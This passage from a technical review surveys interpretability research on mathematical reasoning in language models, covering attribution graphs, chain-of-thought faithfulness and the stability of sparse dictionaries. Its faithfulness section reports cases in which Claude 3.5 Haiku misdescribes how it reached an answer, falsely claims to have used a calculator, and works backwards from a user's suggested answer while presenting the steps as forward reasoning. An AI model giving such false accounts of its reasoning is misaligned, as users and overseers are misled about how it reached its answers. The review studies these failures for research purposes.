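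*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up, applies almost the same method to lines of Python, C++ and Java written by Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o labelled the lines as correct or wrong. The paper reports that graph statistics predict errors better than confidence measures and methods that track activations from layer to layer, and that editing nodes in the graph can correct faulty code. The total number of active features again differs between correct and wrong lines, by 0.50 standard deviations, but it probably grows with text length here too.

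*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to images, comparing the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) is more useful for learning what graphs add. It appends a measure of the model's attention graph to the input of four step verifiers, so that researchers can compare each verifier with and without the measure.

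## Whether written working matches the internal computation

A step can be correct and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model solves (2 + 3) × 4 by writing "5 × 4" and then "20". It may have multiplied the 5 it wrote by 4, or it may have computed 20 straight from the original expression. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls these stepwise and skip-step reasoning. If $e_1$ is the original expression, $e_2$ the line the model writes next and $\hat f_2$ the model's way of producing the last line, then

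$$\text{stepwise: } \hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2), \qquad \text{skip-step: } \hat f_2(e_1, e_2) = f(e_1)$$

where $f_2$ is the correct rule for the last step and $f$ gives the correct answer to the whole problem. When $e_2$ is correct, both give the same text. They differ only if someone changes the middle line. After "6 × 4", a stepwise model writes 24 and a skip-step model still writes 20.

Most research on faithfulness uses behavioural tests of this kind. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises their results, which show that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it and that some keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A distilled model that writes "Wait" without visibly checking its answer raises a similar doubt about whether the text reflects the computation. Sparse features offer a way to compare the two.

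### A model's account of its own addition

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in school and wrote that it had "carried the 1". They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as when the prompt contained only the sum.

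The account is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5, but the graph contains no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that it cannot report on.

The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. It is a false report, which is different from an unfaithful chain of thought. If the model had written out the columns first, it could have used each written digit in the next step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written working is likely to differ from the internal computation in models of any size, because they compute in parallel and write in sequence. The addition case fits that argument well, but it covers only the computation within a single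 pass.

### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also traced intermediate steps that the model wrote before its final answer.

| Problem | What the model writes | What the graph shows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The correct root | Features that compute the square root of 64 | Changing a suggested answer |
| cos(23423) | A value it says came from a calculator | No sign of a calculation | None |
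| cos(23423), with a suggested final answer of 4 | 0.8 | 4 divided by 5 | Changing the suggestion; inhibiting features |

In the square-root case, the written step matches the graph. In the second case, the model has no calculator, so its claim to have used one is false whatever the graph contains. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They think the model is guessing, but they can't rule out a computation that their method misses. The guess might also be informed, because cosines cluster near 1 and −1. The cosine of a random angle is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 percent of the time.

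In the third case, the user claims to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The next step of the solution multiplies the cosine by 5, so the cosine must be 0.8 to give 4. In the graph, features for 5 lead to features for dividing by 5. These and the features for the suggested 4 activate features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promote the digit 8. The model therefore gets 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, but its written working presents this as a forward step.

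The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. Someone checking the step to one decimal place would accept it, although the model didn't get the number from the cosine.

Inhibiting each group of features in the third graph weakened the features downstream, as the graph predicted. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8, and inhibiting the later groups made a response starting with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer in the cosine problem, the model consistently produced working that ended at the new suggestion. When they changed it in the square-root problem, the model still computed 8 as the root of 64 and reached the correct answer every time, despite some second-guessing.

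Changing the suggested answer provides the best evidence that the two cases differ, and that test doesn't require looking inside the model. The graph and the inhibition tests also show that the model reaches the suggested answer by dividing it by 5 to find a cosine that fits. A model could instead reach the same answer by writing an arbitrary cosine and then getting the multiplication wrong.

The graph doesn't explain why the model uses the suggestion at all, because the method holds attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, and they describe the backwards-reasoning example as somewhat artificial. Since their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, the three successes show that such mismatches exist and that a graph can sometimes expose them, but not how common the mismatches are.

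### Patching features into direct answers

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used many more problems. They studied two models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on up to 1,000 GSM8K problems per condition. Each problem appeared in two prompts. The direct prompt contained only the question, while the chain-of-thought prompt put three worked examples before it. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt on the residual stream at layer 2, always at the last token. They then patched features from the chain-of-thought run into the direct run and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

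$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{direct}}(\text{answer})$$

In the larger model, copying the two features that differed most between the runs raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5 with the smaller dictionary and more than 3.2 with the larger one. The gains shrank to about 1.8 and 2.4 as the researchers copied more features. In the smaller model, copying features lowered the log-probability by as much as 8 with the smaller dictionary and about 3 with the larger one. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

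The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it contains no written working by the model. The worked examples are for other problems, and the researchers recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The copied features may carry information such as "a worked solution with a numerical answer comes next", which would help on any problem.

A rise in log-probability is also hard to interpret without the starting value. A gain of 2.5 multiplies the probability by about 12, which could raise it from 4 to 49 percent or from 0.01 to 0.12 percent. In the second case, the model would still almost never give the right answer.

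The random control creates a further difficulty. In the larger model, copying random features often worked better than copying the ones that differed most. Chen and colleagues infer that useful information is spread across many features. But they describe drawing the random features from the whole dictionary, which has about 10,000 entries in its smaller version. If 100 of these are active, most draws of 20 would contain none of them, and copying inactive features should do almost nothing. Some of the gain may therefore come from passing the activation through the SAE, whatever the researchers copy. A run that encodes and decodes the direct activation without copying anything would test this. (Elsewhere the paper describes the random features as ones that the chain-of-thought prompt had activated, which would weaken this objection.)

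Using two separately trained dictionaries adds to the problem, because their features need not correspond. The paper's evidence on interpretability is also weak. Labels for the larger model's features predicted their activity with an average score of 0.056 for the chain-of-thought prompt and −0.013 for the direct one. The difference is statistically significant, but a perfect score is 1, so even the chain-of-thought labels predict almost nothing about the features' activity.

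A higher answer probability shows that the patched activations contain something helpful. To show that written working is faithful, researchers also need evidence that the helpful part is what the working describes. One useful control is to patch in activations from a different problem, which can't contain the right intermediate results. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) does this with attention heads on 32 word problems and still finds some improvement, so part of what patching transfers is evidently not specific to the problem.

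### Features shared by direct answers and written working

The most direct attempt to measure faithfulness with sparse features over many problems is by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They tested five models on four benchmarks, using the same SAE for both runs at each layer. In one run the model answers directly, and in the other it answers after writing its own working. The researchers find the features that are active at the answer position in both runs, remove them from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the model's answer $\hat y$ falls:

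$$\Delta p = P(\hat y) - P(\hat y \mid \text{shared features removed})$$

They interpret a large $\Delta p$ as a sign that the written working is faithful. The table shows averages over all layers. The control removes other active features with about the same total size. ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | GSM8K, shared features | GSM8K, control | ARC-Easy, shared features |
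|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.160 | 0.034 | 0.795 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.169 | 0.066 | 0.924 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.479 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.810 |

Except in Llama, the shared features clearly matter more than the control features. $\Delta p$ can't exceed the probability the model started with, so a smaller $\Delta p$ in mathematics than in science doesn't show that working is much less faithful in mathematics. A fall from 0.20 to 0.01 counts as only 0.19, although it removes nearly all of the starting probability, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as 0.3. Models probably give GSM8K answers a low probability when they can't write any working. Consistent with this, removing Qwen3-8B's strongest features on GSM8K lowered the probability by 0.188 in the direct run and by 0.739 after the model had written its working.

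It is also doubtful that $\Delta p$ measures faithfulness. If a model settles on option B at once, writes a justification and then answers B, both runs should contain the features that led to B. Removing them would lower the probability a lot, so the justification would score as faithful. A model whose answer depends on its working might use different features in the two runs and get a low score. Wang and colleagues show that removing features for the answer letters makes almost no difference, which rules out the simplest version of this problem. But they found those features by encoding each letter on its own, so they may have missed a feature for having chosen B.

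They also kept only problems on which the two runs gave the same answer. This avoids confusing faithfulness with the accuracy gained from writing out the working, but it leaves out the problems where the working changed the answer.

The results show that overlap between features is a poor substitute for an intervention. Problems with above-median overlap were only 8 percent more likely than average to have an above-median $\Delta p$. In a case study on a logic question, some features that mattered to the answer had no counterpart in the written working.

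### Detecting unfaithful working

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to classify individual solutions as faithful or unfaithful. For each sentence written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they pick a few informative tokens and trace a small attribution graph, using the transcoders from Zhao and colleagues' error detector. A network turns each graph into a vector, and a second vector comes from the model's average activation over the sentence. They then compare the two sequences of vectors, including the links between sentences, and treat a large distance as a sign of unfaithful working.

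On algebra problems from the AQuA collection, the method classified 77.0 percent of solutions correctly, compared with 73.7 percent for a language model that read only the text and 63.0 percent for Zhao and colleagues' method. The 3.3-point lead over the text-only model is small, since the standard error would be about 4 points with 100 test solutions. The graph methods and the other methods may also have been tested on different sets of solutions, because the graph methods' accuracies are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 solutions, while the other methods' figures fit a set of about 75.

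The labels limit what this accuracy means. They come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), in which people marked signs of after-the-fact reasoning or broken chains of logic in more than 1,000 solutions by four models. The annotators could read the text but not the computation, so they could catch a claim to have used a calculator, but Claude's account of carrying the 1 would look sound to them. Training also increases the distance for solutions labelled unfaithful and decreases it for the rest, so a large distance is a learned prediction of the label, not an independent measurement of mismatch. The detector transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects, with most F1 scores less than half of those achieved by training on the target subject.

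### No established rate of mismatch

None of this work shows how often written mathematical working misdescribes the computation behind it. Shen and colleagues measure agreement with human labels. Wang and colleagues report a continuous score with no threshold for calling a solution unfaithful, and they say there is no ground truth to check such measures against.

The measures don't agree well with one another either. For Llama-3.1-8B on logic questions, $\Delta p$ correlated at about 0.1 with tests that alter the written text and at 0.30 with Shen and colleagues' distance. A larger distance is supposed to mean less faithful working and a larger $\Delta p$ more faithful working, so these two measures tend to disagree about which working is more faithful, unless Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of one.

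There may be no single rate at which written working is faithful to the internal computation. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from earlier behavioural studies that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and structure of the working. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues estimate which written parts of a particular solution affect later ones, without using sparse features. This can show that an answer depends on a line, but not that the model computed the line in the way the line describes.

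Researchers could calibrate the feature-based measures on models whose process they know. They could train one small model to calculate from its written intermediate results and another to ignore them, then edit those results to confirm that the models differ. They could then check whether each measure distinguishes the two models when both write the same text.

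## Whether the decomposition describes the model

Feature-based measures of faithfulness assume that the features belong to the model and are not just products of the dictionary. One way to check this is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights. If the features are real units of the model, the new run should find roughly the same ones.

### Retraining the dictionary

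Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared.

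Venhoff and colleagues ran a similar test on one of the small SAEs that sort a reasoning model's sentences into categories. It has 15 features, and on average 14 of them (93.3 percent) matched between seeds.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Matched with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| ORZ-7B, averaged over sentences | 15 | 93.3% |

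The rows cover different models and use slightly different matching rules, so the trend is only suggestive. But when Paulo and Belrose varied the dictionary size for a single model, the overlap fell as the dictionary grew.

A dictionary of 15 features can capture only the largest differences between sentences, and the data largely determine what those are. A larger dictionary must also divide up the smaller differences, and because many divisions give nearly the same error, the result depends more on the starting point. The small dictionary is therefore more stable but less detailed. A category like "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" covers both expanding a bracket and cancelling a fraction, and it can't show how a model adds 36 and 59 to get 95.

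Features that do not reappear in a second SAE can still have convincing labels. One of Paulo and Belrose's features fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fires, but the other SAE had no similar feature. A good label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is a unit of the model. Similarly, coherent labels for groups of features mostly did not describe the mechanism of addition.

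The GPT-2 figure comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a study of 96 SAEs trained on the same layer. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they fire. Yet the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, although each SAE divided that region differently.

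The plane with three directions 120 degrees apart shows how this can happen. If all three directions turn by 60 degrees, the new set can still rebuild any point in the plane from two features at a time. But each new direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any old one, so none would count as a match.

Unstable features fire less often on average. A very active feature like 4416, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a monitor of trial-and-error reasoning, may therefore be more stable than a feature for something rare, such as abandoning a failed approach. Researchers who make a claim about either feature should retrain the SAE and check whether the feature reappears.

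### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a good dictionary reconstructs only part of a model's activations. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared several ways of training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B. The best version left 27 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and under 4 percent in the last. The middle layers may matter most for mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the 28 neurons that carry out base-10 addition are in layer 18 of 32.

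Attribution graphs put the unexplained remainder in error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such node for each token position and layer. A decomposition that misses a quarter of the variance may miss more or less than a quarter of the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models from the most active neurons plus a small learned correction. These models reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but matched the original model's predictions better, so some of the variance that transcoders capture has little effect on behaviour.

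The decomposition also omits attention, which is a serious gap for logic, where much of the task is choosing the relevant rule. Crosscoders are meant to find features that span several layers, but *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers effectively drive each feature on average, and that many of these features detect surface patterns such as digits.

### Circuits with missing steps

A transcoder can reproduce every MLP output and still misdescribe how the model computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with the logical function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its second layer used the first layer's results. The cross-layer transcoder they trained on it gave the right outputs with no active features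 in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so the circuit looked like a lookup table even though the network does a two-step calculation.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. In a common design, the cost of a feature depends on the combined length of its decoder directions:

$$\text{cost}_i \propto z_i \sqrt{\sum_{l} \lVert d_i^{\,l} \rVert^2}$$

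where $d_i^{\,l}$ is what feature $i$ writes to layer $l$. At strength 1, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers costs √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer cost 4. With TopK the bias is stronger still, because a feature counts once no matter how many layers it writes to. Training therefore favours early features that write later results directly.

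Evidence from real language models is preliminary because nobody knows their true circuits. The researchers found cases where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder also used 13.8 active features per token in layer 3, compared with an average of 10, although early layers are easy to reconstruct. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a small lookup table can cover them. A table for adding any two numbers below 1,000 would need a million entries.

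Per-layer transcoders can also misdescribe the model's computation. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a network that computes the absolute value of each number as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the pair (3, −2) came up often in training, a transcoder could use one fewer feature by recognising the pair, although the network handles the two numbers separately.

This affects how much we can infer from the addition graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came from a cross-layer transcoder. The suppression tests still support two separate routes, but they are weaker evidence about how many steps each route takes, or whether each lookup table feature represents a single step in the model.

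### Features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features closely match single neurons, even though researchers built transcoders to replace neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open transcoders with the MLPs they imitate. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, such features made up 7 percent of one dictionary but 53 percent of the features active on a typical token.

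Neuron features also tend to be stable across seeds. In most of the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained with a new seed, more than half of the shared features were neuron features. Even a dictionary of a million features shared only about 22,000, close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations count separately. But this depends on the training method. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, about 67,000 features were shared, but only 13,000 were neuron features, and nobody has explained the rest.

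The arithmetic case uses the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they make up 0.2 percent of the neurons in their layer, and the model still adds well when the layer's other neurons are set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 87 of a transcoder's 131,072 features write to the same part of activation space as these neurons. Of the 87 features, 63 closely match a neuron's output direction and 24 match less closely.

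| Contribution removed from the layer | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 63 close matches, subtracted twice | 43.7% |
| The 24 weaker matches | No noticeable change |

The paper's main text attributes the fall to 30.6 percent to neuron features, but its appendix shows that this figure comes from removing all 87. Removing only the 63 close matches causes a fall of just 19 points. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artifacts of incomplete training because removing them alone does nothing. But this doesn't easily explain why the model loses a further 45 points when they are removed along with the 63. More likely, the model has more signal than it needs, so losing the weaker contributions matters only once the stronger ones are gone.

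For this kind of arithmetic, neurons seem to be enough. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced neurons directly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found some that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, and whether the sum is even. Using neurons also avoids training a dictionary, whose features can vary with the random seed.

This doesn't show that neurons are good units of analysis in general. They are easy to interpret only at their highest activations, and they represent narrow concepts poorly. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Neuron features are also less common in early layers, where they made up at most a third of the nodes in attribution graphs. Many of the proposed reasoning features come from SAEs on the residual stream, which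 has no neurons to copy. Researchers who use transcoders should at least run the same analysis on neurons and explain what the dictionary adds.

### When features can be identified

Theorists have asked when a sparse decomposition has a unique answer at all. (The theorem on why sparsity may favour verbal cues assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions.) One classical condition uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that can cancel out in a weighted sum. If at most $k$ features are active at once and

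$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

then only one set of $k$ strengths can produce a given activation. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that classifiers can preserve this property in their representations, on the assumption that sparse variables with a suitable structure generated the data.

The three directions in the plane cancel when added together, and no two of them do, so their spark is 3. The answer is guaranteed to be unique if the spark is more than twice the number of active features, which is true for one active feature but not for two. With two, if negative strengths are allowed, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation. Allowing only positive strengths makes the answer unique again. But the simple encoder in the worked example still recovered 1.5 and 1.5 where the true strengths were 3 and 3, so an SAE can miss the answer even when it is unique.

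Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has a rival that rebuilds the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. They also prove a positive result, which requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

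for all strengths $z$ on the features that are active in any two samples taken together. This means that features which occur together must be close to perpendicular. The theorem also assumes that the reconstruction error is small on practically all activations, and that features appear in varied combinations and at varied strengths. Two SAEs that meet these conditions nearly agree on both the dictionary and the active features, apart from order and sign, and any disagreement vanishes as the error goes to zero.

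Real SAEs fall short of this. On Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, two standard SAEs agreed on about 23 of them after their features were matched. Allowing features to have negative strengths raised the number to about 31. SAEs with a more powerful encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but agreed on only about 22, even though they were almost perfectly consistent on artificial data built from a known dictionary. Lower error doesn't guarantee agreement while the error is still substantial.

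*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies how far a decomposition can depart from the model when the wording changes. In an SAE for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing one word with a synonym preserved about 13 of the 20 strongest features, and a full paraphrase preserved about 7. Part of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, for example, changed its predicted next token for 21 percent of the one-word replacements.

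Ladner and Althoff also prove upper bounds on the error of SAEs and transcoders over a whole region of activations around a sentence, while ordinary tests measure error only on individual sentences. In GPT-2, the bounds were substantially higher than the measured errors, and the gap grew in later layers. Retraining an SAE to resist changes in activations within such a region cut its bound by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay active. These guarantees apply to one layer at a time and to regions built from sampled activations, so they don't cover the full model.

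*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. The theorem rules out a short, fully correct account of a whole language model, but it does not rule out one of how the model adds two-digit numbers, because that behaviour may be far simpler than the model.

### Sparse weights and decomposed parameters

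Two other approaches avoid training a replacement for the MLPs. One is to train a model that is easier to decompose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar training loss.

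The clearest example is a circuit that closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and classify it as single or double, and an attention head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit works with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails at the task without it. The researchers also partly explained how a model keeps track of a variable's type. One attention step copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later one retrieves the type when the variable is used again. This is similar to looking up a fact in a logic problem. The copied name presumably lets the later step find the right definition, which would help explain why the model attends there, while an attribution graph with frozen attention does not explain this.

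*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in a weight-sparse model have an interpretable role of their own, far more than in an ordinary model. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes such models as extremely expensive to train and run, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

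The other approach takes apart the weights of an existing model. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the company Goodfire, split each weight matrix into many simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \quad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

For each token, a second network estimates each piece's importance, from $g_c = 0$ (removable) to $g_c = 1$ (necessary). The model's output must stay nearly the same however the unimportant pieces are weakened, even when an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary in a simple ablation test. The stricter test also covers removing only one of them, which shifts the score by 3, so both count as necessary.

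Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces cover attention as well as MLPs, including computations spread over several heads, which would help in studying inference. As a demonstration, they edited the weights to change how the model predicts emoticons. Earlier work used a related method to find induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in a toy transformer. These tasks involve matching and copying, and are much simpler than the arithmetic that researchers have traced with transcoders.

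### The gap to current systems

By 2026, AI systems were proving previously unproved theorems, but most of the evidence on sparse features and reasoning comes from open models with up to 32 billion parameters and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in 2024. The public tools for attribution graphs cover even smaller models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model with about a billion parameters among the models that one widely used library supports.

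Researchers can train a dictionary on a large model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2024, but explaining a long argument is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time, and that summarising a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult. If each token needs its own graph and a researcher needs one to two hours per graph, a proof of 10,000 tokens would take five to ten years of full-time work. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) adds that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Two-digit addition fits that description much better than research mathematics does.

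Another obstacle is that many newer large open models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. One such model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen, has 131,584 neurons in a single layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder for that layer had features matching only about a quarter of them, compared with up to 93 percent in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. They recommend at least four times as many features as neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixtures of experts.
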